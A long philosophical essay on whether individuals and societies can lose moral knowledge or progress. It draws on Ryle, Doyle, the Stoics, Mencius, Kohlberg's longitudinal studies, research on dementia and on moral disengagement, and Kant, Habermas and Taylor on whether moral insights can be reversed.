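Doyle asks instead what is odd about remembering a moral truth. A shopper is reaching for a steak when it suddenly occurs to her that it is wrong to eat meat. She doesn't recall how she came to think so, no reasons come to mind, and she has no particular feelings about eating meat. She trusts her memory and goes to find something vegetarian. Doyle thinks there is something second-best about acting on this memory, even if eating meat is wrong and she once had excellent grounds for thinking so. By contrast, nobody would object if she bought a present because she suddenly remembered that a friend's birthday was next weekend.

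In Doyle's view, the shopper's trouble is that she doesn't care, not that she has forgotten her reasons. Robert Hopkins has proposed that we have the right to a moral belief only if we grasp the moral grounds for it. Doyle replies that many of our moral beliefs rest on a feeling we can't put into words, and that if such a feeling counts as grasping the grounds, it is hard to say why trusting one's memory doesn't.

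Doyle and Ryle both accept internalism, the view that moral knowledge necessarily comes with some motivation to act on it, but Doyle defends a weaker version. Ryle seems to have thought that nobody could really believe something was wrong without being moved by it. Doyle thinks that such a belief is possible, but that it doesn't fit our concept of a genuine moral belief. A comparison borrowed from Jon Tresan illustrates this. Nothing counts as a planet unless it orbits a star, so the Earth could exist in a universe without stars, but it wouldn't be a planet there. Similarly, a person could believe that eating meat is wrong without being moved by that belief, but it wouldn't be a genuine moral belief.

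So Doyle can allow that people forget moral truths. Someone can forget a moral belief that doesn't move her, just as she can forget any other belief. But she can't lose genuine moral knowledge, the kind that comes with caring, merely by forgetting it. The weaker version also makes better sense of depression. A depressed woman may believe that she ought to ring her sister yet feel no motivation to do it. Ryle would have to say she knows only what other people call wrong, which seems unkind and untrue.

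But this reopens the gap in Ryle's argument. If the belief and the caring can exist apart, someone who has both could apparently lose the belief and keep the caring. Doyle follows Aquinas in assuming that nobody can forget knowledge that is necessarily connected with motivation. The comparison with planets doesn't support that assumption. Earth would stop being a planet if the Sun vanished, but there would also be no planet Earth if the Earth itself vanished.

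### Forgetting a verdict, or the reasons for it

A person can forget that something is wrong and still care about what makes it wrong. Suppose a man on his way home from minor surgery, still sedated, hears a radio programme about a chocolate company that mistreats its pickers. He is indignant and decides that it would be wrong to buy from the company. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, lists benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, among the drugs that can stop people from storing memories. A week later the man remembers nothing of the programme and buys the chocolate. He has forgotten that buying it is wrong, but he hasn't changed as a person, because he would be as indignant as before if someone told him about the pickers again.

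A defender of Ryle might say that the man has forgotten only a fact about a company, and that he knew all along that it is wrong to support people who mistreat their workers. Doyle says something similar about a shopper who remembers that a company has a bad moral reputation but not why. This reply is fair in both cases, but it won't always work. Suppose a woman's cousin is thinking of paying a surrogate mother. The woman thinks hard about the ethics for a week and reaches a view. Ten years later she still knows all the relevant facts but can't remember what she concluded. "I forget what I decided about that" is an ordinary thing to say, even about a moral question.

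People don't ordinarily say "I forget whether torture is wrong." The woman's view of torture is probably harder to forget than her view of surrogacy because it is tied to so much else in her, such as her horror of pain and her anger at bullies. It could hardly disappear while these stayed as they were. She reached her view of surrogacy after a week's thinking, and it may never have had much to do with how she felt about anything. Doyle extends Ryle's point to single truths, such as that it is wrong to break a promise. This seems right, but the point doesn't extend to every moral conclusion that someone has reached. This matters for moral progress because a new moral insight may begin like the woman's view of surrogacy, as a conclusion that people accept because of an argument and haven't yet learned to feel.

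People can also remember a verdict but forget the reasons for it. A man who gave up hunting at twenty, after long arguments with a friend, may not remember any of the arguments at sixty. If he still can't bear to see a wounded deer, Doyle could count him as having genuine moral knowledge, because he still cares. If he refuses to hunt only because he remembers deciding it was wrong, he is like the shopper in the meat aisle. He would behave the same way in both cases for now, but without the reasons or the feeling, he would probably find it harder to say no when his son-in-law invites him to a shoot.

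### Remembering a rule and no longer caring

The opposite case is harder for Ryle. An accountant who used to lie awake over small dishonesties now steals from his clients without a qualm. If asked, he would cheerfully agree that stealing is wrong. Ryle has to say that the accountant no longer knows the difference between right and wrong, or knows only what other people call wrong. But most of us would say that he does know the difference, and would hold that knowledge against him.

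Calling the accountant ignorant might even seem to excuse him. Bernecker (2021), in *The Moral Excusability of Forgetting*, asks whether someone could be blamelessly ignorant of a moral truth, such as that one ought to be tolerant of differences, or whether such ignorance always implies a lack of good will. The accountant's ignorance clearly does imply this, since a lack of good will is exactly what is wrong with him. If his "ignorance" is just not caring, it can't excuse him for not caring. Still, it seems more natural to say, as Doyle does, that he has kept a belief but lost what would make it a genuine moral belief.

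Whichever description we choose, the accountant's loss doesn't resemble forgetting. Bernecker cites evidence that people can typically recognise forgotten items at rates well above chance, relearn them faster than they first learned them, and often recall them when given the right cue. The woman who forgot her view of surrogacy might need only an old letter to her cousin to remember it, but the accountant could read a whole diary of his old scruples and feel only amusement.

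Instructions can even affect what people forget. In an experiment by Joslyn and Oakes that Bernecker describes, participants told to forget recalled about 24 per cent fewer personal events from the previous week than those told to keep remembering. It is hard to imagine such an instruction making people forget that theft is wrong.

Forgetting and not caring are connected, though. Bernecker notes that if you forget your partner's birthday, people take it as a sign that your partner doesn't matter enough to you. One missed birthday may mean very little. But if a manager forgets before every weekly meeting that a colleague in a wheelchair can't use the stairs, we may fairly conclude that he doesn't much care whether she gets there. He forgets an ordinary fact, which Ryle's argument doesn't rule out, but his forgetting may be the first sign of the kind of change Ryle had in mind.

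### Amnesia

Amnesia seems to support Ryle. A woman who wakes in hospital without knowing her name, her job or her children's faces would have to learn these things again, but we wouldn't expect anyone to have to teach her that it is wrong to hit the nurse. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) discusses research that fits this expectation, in which people treat lasting moral character as more essential to someone's identity than memory. But that research is about how people think of identity, so it doesn't show whether amnesia leaves a patient's morality intact.

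Doyle quotes a more troubling case from Robert Howell, in which someone loses his moral beliefs through brain damage and then finds out what they were. He could accept them on trust, as he might accept that he used to live in Leeds, but this probably wouldn't restore what he had lost. Ryle would presumably deny that the man had forgotten right and wrong, on the grounds that the injury had changed him instead. Even if that is the correct use of "forgotten", the loss would still matter to his family.

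### What the puzzle proves

Even if Ryle is right about the central cases, and nobody simply forgets that cruelty is wrong, a person who used to know it could still lose that knowledge by ceasing to care. Ryle's argument limits how moral knowledge can be lost, but doesn't show that it can't be lost. He saw this, and warned readers not to credit our knowledge of right and wrong with "an inspiring kind of indelibility".

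The puzzle also can't show how often people stop caring. "I have forgotten that torture is wrong" would sound just as absurd in a country where half the population had lost its scruples as in one where almost nobody had.

If Ryle is right, however, that affects how people might keep their moral knowledge. Reminders can help someone who still cares but has forgotten a particular verdict, like the woman who forgot her view of surrogacy. They are unlikely to help the accountant much, since he or she already remembers the rule. If McGrath is right about the blind spot, some people who have lost their moral knowledge won't look for help, because they can't see that they need it.

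## Can a good person become worse?

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, disagreed about whether a good person could become worse. Diogenes Laertius reports in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925) that Cleanthes thought virtue could not be lost, because a virtuous person's grasp of things is certain. Chrysippus, who led the school after him, thought drunkenness or melancholy could destroy virtue.

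The Stoics considered melancholy a disease caused by black bile. Ahonen (2019) explains in *Ancient philosophers on mental illness* that they left its treatment to doctors, but thought that anger and fear came from a person's own beliefs and called for philosophy. So Chrysippus conceded only a little when he accepted that a virtuous person could lose their virtue through wine, illness or a strong drug, since he apparently did not think bad company could have the same effect.

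Cleanthes wouldn't concede even that much. The Stoics thought the soul was a physical thing, a mixture of heat and air, and Ahonen suggests that Cleanthes expected virtue to make the soul stable enough to withstand black bile. His followers added that a good man is always exercising his mind. If so, he could never get out of practice, though it is unclear how he could exercise his mind while asleep.

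The dispute was about a perfect person, the sage, and the Stoics doubted that any had ever lived. They also held that there is nothing between virtue and vice, just as a stick is either straight or crooked. On this view, an ordinarily kind woman who turns cruel at sixty had no virtue to lose. Aristotle's followers allowed for a state of moral improvement between the two, which is more useful here because everyone we might worry about is in it. According to Ahonen, even the Stoic Chrysippus thought that a sage overcome by drink or melancholy would be in a condition that was neither virtue nor vice.

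### Passion and daily damage

Thomas Aquinas allowed more ordinary causes. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether prudence can be lost through forgetfulness?*, he follows Aristotle in denying that forgetting alone can take away prudence, his term for practical wisdom. He holds that the main act of prudence is to command, which means applying what a person knows to what he wants and does. He says passion corrupts prudence, and quotes the Bible on lust and on bribes, which blind even the prudent.

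Aquinas adds that forgetting can still hinder prudence, because a person needs knowledge to command well. A magistrate who has forgotten the details of a tenancy law may evict the wrong family even though he wants only to be just. Aquinas also says that prudence requires both memory and practice in commanding rightly. He doesn't say what happens to someone who goes without such practice for years, but his answer allows for some decline.

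The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, described a slower process. Ox Mountain was once covered with fine trees, but it stood near a large city and people cut them down. Rain and dew brought up new shoots, but cattle and sheep ate them. Mencius thought people damage their own goodness in much the same way, by what they do day after day. A night's rest restores a little of it, but if the damage goes on long enough, rest can no longer make up for it, and the person ends up not far from a beast.

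Mencius thinks that assuming a bad man never had any goodness in him is like seeing a mountain stripped of its trees and supposing it never had any. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a person who turned cruel can't really have been kind.

Mencius also says that anything will die without nourishment, which sounds more like neglect than damage. He then quotes a saying of Confucius whose Chinese verb means to grasp or hold, and most translators render it that way. The translation published by the Wabash Center has "Use it and you will keep it", which sounds like advice about practising a skill. But a person can let go of something without being out of practice at holding it. Elsewhere Mencius remarks that people know to look for their stray dogs and chickens, but not for their lost hearts.

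These writers suggest that a person might get worse through illness or intoxication, strong passion, repeated wrongdoing, or perhaps neglect, which is the only one of these that resembles skill decay.

### Kohlberg's stages

Psychologists have followed people's moral reasoning for longer than most other parts of moral functioning. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes how Lawrence Kohlberg began in the 1950s by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. One story he told them was about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist is charging $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him to make. Heinz can raise only half, so he breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg was more interested in the reasons a boy gave than in whether he approved of the theft, and he sorted these reasons into three levels of two stages each.

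- Preconventional: at stage 1, children think an act is wrong if authorities forbid and punish it. At stage 2, they think in terms of fair deals and of what suits the person acting. One boy said that Heinz needn't steal the drug if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking.
- Conventional: at stage 3, people emphasise good motives and concern for those close to them. At stage 4, they emphasise laws and duties that keep society going.
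- Postconventional: at stage 5, people ask which rights and procedures any good society would uphold. At stage 6, they appeal to universal principles of justice. Kohlberg later stopped scoring stage 6 because he had found nobody who reasoned in this way consistently.

Kohlberg claimed that people move through the stages in a fixed order and don't go back. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, he thought that each stage keeps what worked in the earlier ones and adds a way of dealing with problems they couldn't solve. This reason has nothing to do with practice. A girl who has understood why a society needs laws can see what is missing from the boy's remark about a younger wife, and to return to stage 2 she would have to stop seeing it. Kohlberg's claim is plausible in the same way as the claim that someone who has learned how a card trick works won't be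 fooled by it again.

### The students who went backwards

Kohlberg soon met an apparent exception. In *Continuities and Discontinuities in Childhood and Adult Moral Development* (1969), he and Richard Kramer reported that about a fifth of the students they followed from high school into college had dropped to something that looked like stage 2. Gross (1980), in *Moral Development Theory*, mentions one who stole a friend's watch because he thought the friend was too trusting, and felt no remorse. Others took up ideologies that glorified the self or some elite group, and considered this the height of maturity. By age 25, these students had moved on to postconventional reasoning.

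Kohlberg came to regard the episode as a transition. The students had noticed that other societies have other rules, had concluded that no rules were binding, and hadn't yet found anything to replace them. Unlike a ten-year-old at stage 2, they had understood the case for the rules before rejecting it. Kohlberg and his colleagues also revised their scoring, so that many high school answers once counted as postconventional now counted as conventional. This reduced the measured decline.

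This is a better reinterpretation than the claim that a lost gain was never real, because evidence could have counted against it. If the students had still been talking like that at 40, it would have been hard to keep calling it a transition. The change in scoring is more worrying, because adjusting the scale until nobody goes backwards on it doesn't show that nobody goes backwards. It also isn't clear that everyone gets through the transition. Gross compares Kohlberg's students with those of William Perry, who studied undergraduates at Harvard and Radcliffe between 1954 and 1963. Nearly all of Perry's students went through a period of relativism and then committed themselves to something, but a few stayed relativists for good, as opportunists who cared mainly about success.

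Whatever stage the thief was really at, he had stolen a friend's watch, so his conduct had got worse even if his reasoning was on its way to something better.

### Twenty years of interviews

The main test of Kohlberg's claim was *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), in which Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues followed 58 of the Chicago boys for twenty years, interviewing them every three or four years. Scores fell from one interview to the next in only about one case in twenty. They fell more often than that when people took the same test twice within a few weeks, so even these few drops may have been measurement errors.

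Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph based on the same study, shows that reasoning at stages 1 and 2 dropped sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 became more common and then less so, while stage 4 kept growing. Stage 5 also increased with age but remained rare. The decline of stage 3 isn't a loss, at least by Kohlberg's standard, because those who left it were moving to higher stages.

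These results are good evidence that moral reasoning seldom goes backwards, but they have limits. All the participants were male, and the group was fairly well off. The researchers developed the new scoring manual partly from interviews with some of the same participants, though they scored the remaining interviews without knowing whose they were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the objection that most people reason at two neighbouring stages at once, and sometimes three. A man who used to appeal mostly to rights and now appeals mostly to the law might therefore have slipped a little without changing his overall stage.

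Other studies mostly agree with Colby's. *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984) reports that moral judgement scores rose between 1977 and 1979. Armon and Dawson, in *Developmental Trajectories in Moral Reasoning Across the Life Span* (1997), interviewed 44 people aged from 5 to 86 at four-year intervals. Scores rose with age among the children, but were more closely related to education than to age among the adults. The study gives no reason to think that ageing alone makes moral reasoning decline, although it can't have included many people of any one age.

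### Medical students

Medical students are a partial exception. In *Changes in Students' Moral Development During Medical School* (2003), Patenaude, Niyonsenga and Fafard gave Kohlberg's interview to students in Quebec in their first year and again at the end of their third. Most of the 54 who completed both interviews stayed at the same stage, about as many went down as up, and the average score fell slightly. Students of that age usually improve, so even a lack of change is surprising. Self and colleagues (1993) had already found no significant improvement over four years in a small group at a Texas medical school.

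Many medical students believe that they have lost some of their ethical principles. *Do Clinical Clerks Suffer Ethical Erosion?* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) reports a survey of third- and fourth-year students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania. Of those who replied, 58 per cent said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 62 per cent said that at least some of their ethical principles had been eroded or lost. Only about a third of the students replied, and those who felt guilty may have been more likely to do so. Some may also have been right to give up the principles they lost, such as a naive belief that a good doctor never gets impatient.

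Still, if even half of these reports are accurate, this kind of loss is common among young people who chose a caring profession. They had plenty of practice, since a student on a ward meets more frightened and helpless people in a week than most of us do in a year. The students often mentioned pressure to fit in with the team and fear of a bad evaluation, which suggests that they were learning something from their seniors rather than forgetting what they knew.

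### Scores and conduct

Stable reasoning scores don't show that conduct is stable. A man can explain why Heinz's wife has a right to live as well at sixty as he could at thirty, and still have become a bully at home. According to Krettenauer and Hertz (2015), in *What Develops in Moral Identities?*, critics have faulted Kohlberg's theory for two major limitations: the difficulty of predicting moral action from moral judgement, and the neglect of emotion and other parts of moral functioning.

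The interviews measure one component of moral functioning, the one most like theoretical understanding. If Aquinas is right that passion corrupts prudence by interfering with the step from knowledge to action, this could happen to someone without lowering their score in Kohlberg's interview. To find out whether people get worse in other ways, we need evidence about what they feel and do.

### When a disease does it

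Chrysippus was right that illness can make a good person worse. In the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, nerve cells die in the front parts of the brain, often when the patient is in his fifties or sixties. His memory may be fairly good at first, but he may grow cold towards his wife, make crude remarks to strangers or take food from other people's plates.

In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2015), Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in California for criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness. They found it in 8.5 per cent of patients, but the rate depended heavily on the diagnosis.

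| Diagnosis | Patients | Share with new criminal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia | 171 | 37% |
| Semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, which mainly damages knowledge of word meanings | 89 | 27% |
| Huntington's disease | 30 | 20% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 8% |

Among patients with the behavioural variant, the offences included theft, trespassing and unwanted sexual advances. The Alzheimer's patients' offences were often traffic violations, which may reflect confusion more than a change in character. The figures come from a specialist clinic, where families are more likely to bring a relative who has been in trouble, so the true rates may be lower. But most unkindness isn't criminal, so the figures miss changes such as a patient no longer caring that his daughter is crying.

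Patients with frontotemporal dementia can behave badly without having forgotten right and wrong. In *Acquired Sociopathy and Frontotemporal Dementia* (2005), Mendez, Chen and colleagues found antisocial behaviour in 16 of 28 such patients, compared with 2 of 29 patients with Alzheimer's disease. In interviews, the 16 were aware of what they had done and knew that it was wrong. They said they were sorry, but they did nothing about it and showed no concern for the consequences.

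This is close to what Ryle would have predicted, since he thought people lose their knowledge of right and wrong by ceasing to care. The patients also had trouble stopping themselves from acting on impulse, though, and a man who can't help grabbing a stranger's sandwich may still care about strangers. Still, people with Alzheimer's disease forget far more, often including their children's names, and most of them don't start stealing.

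Strohminger and Nichols, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), asked 248 relatives of patients how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change, followed by relatives of Alzheimer's patients. Relatives of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys the ability to move, reported the least. Moral change in the patient was the best predictor of the answers, and memory loss made hardly any difference once the researchers had taken moral change into account.

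Strohminger and Nichols think this is because people regard moral traits as the most important part of who someone is. Another, simpler reason may be that the relationship itself has changed. A wife can go on loving a husband who forgets their wedding, and can tell him about it again. If he becomes indifferent to her, "he's a stranger" may be her most accurate way of describing the change. Relatives who saw more change in the patient's identity also tended to report that their relationship with the patient had worsened.

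People naturally hope that the old goodness is still there behind the illness. Ahonen reports that some Platonists in antiquity held a similar view of the soul in general. They thought illness could stop the soul from working without harming it, so that it would resume when the body recovered. The physician Galen disagreed. He observed that mental illness often distorts a person's thinking and does not merely stop it, and he took this as a sign that the soul depends on the body throughout.

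The Platonists' picture suits drunkenness fairly well. If a gentle man insults his host after a bottle of wine and is mortified the next morning, it seems wrong to say that he lost his gentleness that evening and regained it by morning. Chrysippus probably chose a bad example. But frontotemporal dementia destroys the tissue that a patient would need to recover, and it has no cure, so the patient's former character probably cannot return.

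### Getting worse without being ill

Frontotemporal dementia is rare, and most people who become morally worse have nothing wrong with their brains. The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He starts from the fact that most people hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. They can avoid this self-condemnation without giving up their standards if they reinterpret what they are doing.

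Bandura describes several ways people can violate their own moral standards without condemning themselves. An officer who orders a village burned might tell himself that it will shorten the war, call it "clearing", or point out that the enemy has done worse. He might say that he was following orders, or that a hundred other people were involved. He might avoid finding out what happened to the villagers, think of them as vermin, or blame them for sheltering the enemy. He could do all of this and still sincerely believe that it is wrong to kill innocent people.

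Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested part of this in 1975. They had participants punish groups of decision-makers with what the participants believed were electric shocks. Participants who had overheard someone describe the group as animals gave stronger shocks than those who had heard a humane description or none. Participants also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the shock level than when they set it alone. The experiment shows that small changes in a situation can make decent people behave badly. But an effect that appears within an hour can't be a loss of character, and presumably the experiment didn't make most of the participants worse people.

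A lasting change would take longer, and Bandura thinks it usually happens gradually. People do something that makes them slightly uncomfortable, find they can tolerate the discomfort, and then do something a little worse. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues found a small version of this in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016). Their participants advised a partner about how much money was in a glass jar, and in some rounds they could gain by exaggerating. In those rounds, they exaggerated more and more as the experiment went on. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, weakened with each further lie, and the size of the drop predicted how much bigger the next lie would be.

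The study involved only small lies about a jar of coins, and it doesn't show that anyone was more dishonest the following week. The result still fits Mencius's idea of daily damage. It is also the opposite of skill decay, because the participants became more dishonest through practice rather than through lack of it.

Institutions can supply the excuses. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared staff at prisons in the American South that carried out death sentences. Members of the execution teams were the most inclined to justify executions, disclaim personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners, and the staff who comforted the prisoners and their families were the least inclined. People who regard executions as just would not call this disengagement. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show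 whether the work changed the executioners or the prisons picked people who already thought that way. The medical students are better evidence of change, since they at least reported what they had been like before.

A single instance of moral disengagement is probably not a loss of moral progress. A nurse who snaps at a patient after a double shift, and tells herself that he was asking for it, has lapsed, but she hasn't become a different sort of nurse. If she tells herself the same thing every day for five years, it becomes hard to say what is left of her kindness apart from her belief that she is kind. That belief may be sincere, and she could probably convince an interviewer of it.

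### Moral identity over a lifetime

If people often drifted away from their values, we might expect moral identity to weaken with age. Researchers usually measure moral identity by asking people how important traits such as honesty, fairness and caring are to them. It is only modestly linked to behaviour, so a stable moral identity would be some reason to expect stable conduct, but not a strong one.

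Most theorists expected moral identity to grow during adolescence and early adulthood. Krettenauer and Hertz report that studies, including two that followed the same people over time, have repeatedly failed to find this growth. The studies haven't found a decline either. But Krettenauer and Hertz point out that the average would stay the same if some people's moral identities became stronger while other people's became weaker. There could therefore be a good deal of loss that the average doesn't show.

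The evidence about later life is mildly encouraging. Krettenauer, Murua and Jia, in *Age-Related Differences in Moral Identity Across Adulthood* (2016), compared 252 people aged 14 to 65 and found that the older adults had, on average, stronger moral identities. But they interviewed each person only once, so the difference may arise because the older participants grew up when people talked more about duty, not because moral identity strengthens with age. Jeremy Frimer and Lawrence Walker suggest that moral identity remains stable once people have integrated their own ambitions with concern for others. They present this as a belief, and nobody has yet followed enough people for long enough to test it.

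Bandura's work on moral disengagement shows another weakness of the measure: people can justify behaving worse and still see themselves as moral. A builder who has persuaded himself that cheating on safety certificates is fine because everyone does it can still sincerely say that honesty matters a great deal to him. A questionnaire about moral identity may therefore miss the people who have declined most.

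### How common is it, and is it like losing a skill?

Nobody knows how many people become morally worse over their lives. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group of people for decades, and ask them and their spouses, colleagues and children how they behave. The existing evidence suggests that moral reasoning rarely declines in healthy adults, that moral identity doesn't decline on average, and that dramatic changes of character are unusual enough for a doctor to suspect a disease when one occurs in middle age. Smaller losses, confined to one part of life, are probably common. The student who used to introduce herself to every patient, and now refers to "the gallbladder in bed six", is probably as good a friend and daughter as she ever was.

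Very little of this looks like skill decay, because most of the people who got worse in these studies had not stopped doing anything. They had a disease, had worked where everyone around them behaved badly, or had done something wrong several times and got used to it. The remedy is also different. A pianist who has neglected her playing needs to play more, but signing more certificates would not help the builder, who needs someone to tell him what happened to a family in one of his houses.

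However, hardly anyone has looked for moral decline through disuse. A proper test would compare people who started out similar but later had very different opportunities to be generous or brave, such as lighthouse keepers and ambulance drivers. If the lighthouse keepers were more selfish after twenty years, and recovered after a few months among other people, the comparison with playing the piano would be much more plausible than it is now.

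## Can a society unlearn a moral insight?

A person who turns cruel has usually stopped caring about something rather than forgotten it. A society might actually forget a moral insight, because its members die and their children are born without it. Several philosophers have nevertheless argued that a society cannot simply go back once it has reached certain insights. Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this argument in a 1798 essay on whether the human race is improving.

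### Kant's spectators

By 1798 the French Revolution had led to the Terror and to war across much of Europe. In *The Contest of Faculties* (also translated as *The Conflict of the Faculties*), Kant leaves open whether the Revolution will succeed, and says it may involve so much misery that no right-thinking person would choose to repeat it. He finds evidence of progress in the reaction of onlookers, who openly sympathised with the revolutionaries although they had nothing to gain and could get into trouble for saying so. Kant infers from the universality of this reaction that human beings share a common character, and from its disinterestedness that this character is moral, or at least has the potential to be. He adds that such a phenomenon is not to be forgotten, because it revealed a capacity for improvement that nobody could have worked out from earlier politics.

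Kant allows that the Revolution's achievements might be lost and everything return to its old course, but he predicts that peoples would then remember what had happened and try again when they got the chance. This fits his earlier dispute with Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that humanity slides back after every few steps forward and stays at roughly the same moral level in all periods. Kant replied in 1793, as Freyenhagen recounts in *Acting irrespective of hope*, that moral progress is sometimes interrupted but never broken off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Kant is best understood as thinking progress possible but not inevitable, even though this reply sounds like a guarantee. Other interpreters disagree.

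The spectators' reaction is weaker evidence than Kant suggests. It wasn't universal, since Edmund Burke watched from England and was appalled. People have also felt selfless enthusiasm for crusades and conquerors. Kant says that true enthusiasm is always for something ideal and purely moral, but this helps only if we can tell true enthusiasm from false. And remembering an event doesn't settle what people learn from it, since a French royalist in 1820 remembered the Revolution for the guillotine.

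Kant also argues that no ruler has ever dared to declare openly that his people have no rights against him, because all his subjects would rise up, even if he had fed and protected them well. If that's true, the idea of rights constrains even rulers who violate them, since they have to pretend to respect those rights. But a ruler can keep up that pretence for a long time. Kant himself expected progress to bring more lawful conduct, not increasingly moral motives.

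### Forgetting at will

In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Jürgen Habermas makes the more general claim that learning processes are irreversible because people can't forget insights at will. They can only repress them or correct them with better ones. Suppose a woman learns that a dirty well, not witchcraft, made her neighbour ill. She can't decide to believe in the witch again, even if she wants someone to blame. She might avoid thinking about the well, or discover that the illness had some third cause, but neither would restore her old, unquestioning belief.

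This is plausible, but it only rules out forgetting at will. People can't forget Latin at will either, yet they often forget it. To show that moral learning is irreversible, Habermas would also have to rule out losses that nobody chose, and these happen easily in a society. After the woman dies, her great-grandchildren, who never heard about the well, can accuse someone of witchcraft without repressing anything.

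Habermas might reply that language preserves what individuals forget. *This Too a History of Philosophy* follows a learning process through three thousand years of Western thought, and Boston Review describes language as the vehicle of this process because it stores what people have learned and lets them challenge it. Children can learn an insight from a word like "racist" without ever meeting the people who first had it. But language only keeps an insight available, and people can stop accepting it. Libraries still hold books defending the divine right of kings, though few readers now believe in it. Part of an insight can also be lost as it is passed on. Rainer Forst finds both progress and loss where Habermas describes religious ideas passing into secular language.

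Habermas still thought moral gains could be lost. Sauer quotes him calling the moral disintegration of an entire "civilised" nation an "ever present possibility" since the twentieth century, evidently with Germany after 1933 in mind. This is compatible with irreversibility if irreversibility concerns what people can do with an insight while they still have it. On that reading, though, the argument doesn't establish how long they will have it.

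### Having to hope

Axel Honneth, who like Habermas belongs to the Frankfurt School of critical theory, takes a different idea from Kant. In "The Irreducibility of Progress", he argues that people commit themselves to a belief in progress by acting. As Freyenhagen reconstructs the argument, anyone who acts on Enlightenment values has to regard them as an advance on what came before. Critics who write books to enlighten readers about the dark side of the Enlightenment therefore rely on the progress they deny. Kant had similarly argued that Mendelssohn must have hoped for better times, or he would not have bothered to publish.

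Freyenhagen thinks this argument forces people into believing in progress and lets its defenders ignore the historical evidence. He also doubts that moral action always requires hope. A prisoner in a camp that he expects nobody to leave alive may share his bread with a dying man just because he thinks the man should have some, without hoping for better times.

Even if moral action did require hope, we could infer little from that about whether moral gains last. On Freyenhagen's account, people can hope only for what they consider neither impossible nor certain, and someone could meet that condition even after every reform in history had collapsed.

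### Changes that remove an error

Charles Taylor offers a better reason to think that some moral changes run in only one direction. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he asks how we could settle a moral dispute if the two sides share no standard for settling it. He answers that we can sometimes judge the change from one view to the other, instead of judging each view separately.

Taylor describes a boy called Pete, who screams at his parents, bosses his younger siblings around and feels cheated all the time. Pete has been assuming, without quite admitting it, that the eldest child deserves more. When he recognises the assumption, he rejects it, and his behaviour improves. Taylor says Pete can be confident he has grown morally because he reached his new view by clearing up a confusion.

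1. Someone moves from view X to view Y.
2. The move consists in removing an error, such as a contradiction, a confusion or the neglect of something relevant.
3. So Y is better than X, whatever else turns out to be true.
4. Going back from Y to X would mean taking up the error again, so nobody could justify it in the same way.

Taylor finds a similar one-way relation in science. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves without a mover, and struggled to explain what kept a cannonball going once it had left the cannon. Later physicists assumed that motion continues unless something interferes. This explained both the cannonball's motion and why it had puzzled the Aristotelians, who had no equally good account of their successors.

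The conclusion in step 3 is only comparative. Taylor allows that a further view, Z, may one day replace Y. Pete might later decide that the eldest should have some privileges, because he does most of the babysitting. He wouldn't be returning to his old view, since he would now have a reason he could state openly.

### The case for slavery after its premises fail

Taylor observes that people who defend atrocities seldom reject the ban on murder. They argue for an exception, for example by claiming that the victims aren't really human or have committed terrible crimes. Defenders of American slavery often argued in a similar way. In 1844 John C. Calhoun, then the US secretary of state, defended slavery in a letter to the British minister in Washington. He cited the 1840 census, which put the rate of insanity and mental disability among black people about ten times higher in the free North than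 in the South, and argued that freedom was bad for black people. But Edward Jarvis, a doctor in Massachusetts, had already found that the figures were worthless, since the census takers had recorded insane black residents in towns that had no black residents.

Calhoun's argument depends on a moral premise, roughly that black people should live under whichever arrangement is better for them, and a factual premise, that freedom drives them mad. Jarvis discredited the evidence for the factual premise. A reader who had believed Calhoun and then studied Jarvis's work would have to give up this defence of slavery. He couldn't justifiably return to it just because the price of cotton had risen. He would need new evidence that freedom causes insanity, and if he found some, he would be correcting Jarvis rather than unlearning what Jarvis had taught him.

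The example also shows that a single correction achieves little. Slaveholders also argued from the Bible, property rights and the needs of the economy, and each argument required its own answer. Taylor describes opponents of women's equality in a similar position. Once they conceded that women are human beings with a claim to equal treatment, they had to explain why equal treatment was unfortunately impossible, and their explanations failed one after another. He doesn't claim that argument alone transformed the status of women.

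A slaveholder could also give up the moral premise. He might say that he knows the people he owns would thrive in freedom, but he wants the cotton. Taylor concedes that practical reason is powerless against someone who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects a basic value. He thinks such people are rare, which may be true. But if more members of a society came to think like this slaveholder, it could become worse without anyone refuting the old arguments.

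Finally, people can be wrong about having removed an error. A recruit to a cult may feel, just as Pete does, that a lifelong confusion has lifted. Taylor's argument supports a change only if the change really removed an error, and feeling clearer doesn't prove that it did.

### No good reason to go back

Taylor's argument supports the claim that a moral change can't be justifiably reversed, meaning that nobody who understands why the change happened could have good grounds for undoing it. It doesn't follow that people won't undo it, as Calhoun's letter shows. In 1844 his argument from the census had already lost its factual basis, yet slavery lasted another twenty-one years, and it took a war to end it. If people can keep up a practice for bad reasons, they can also bring one back for bad reasons, or simply for profit.

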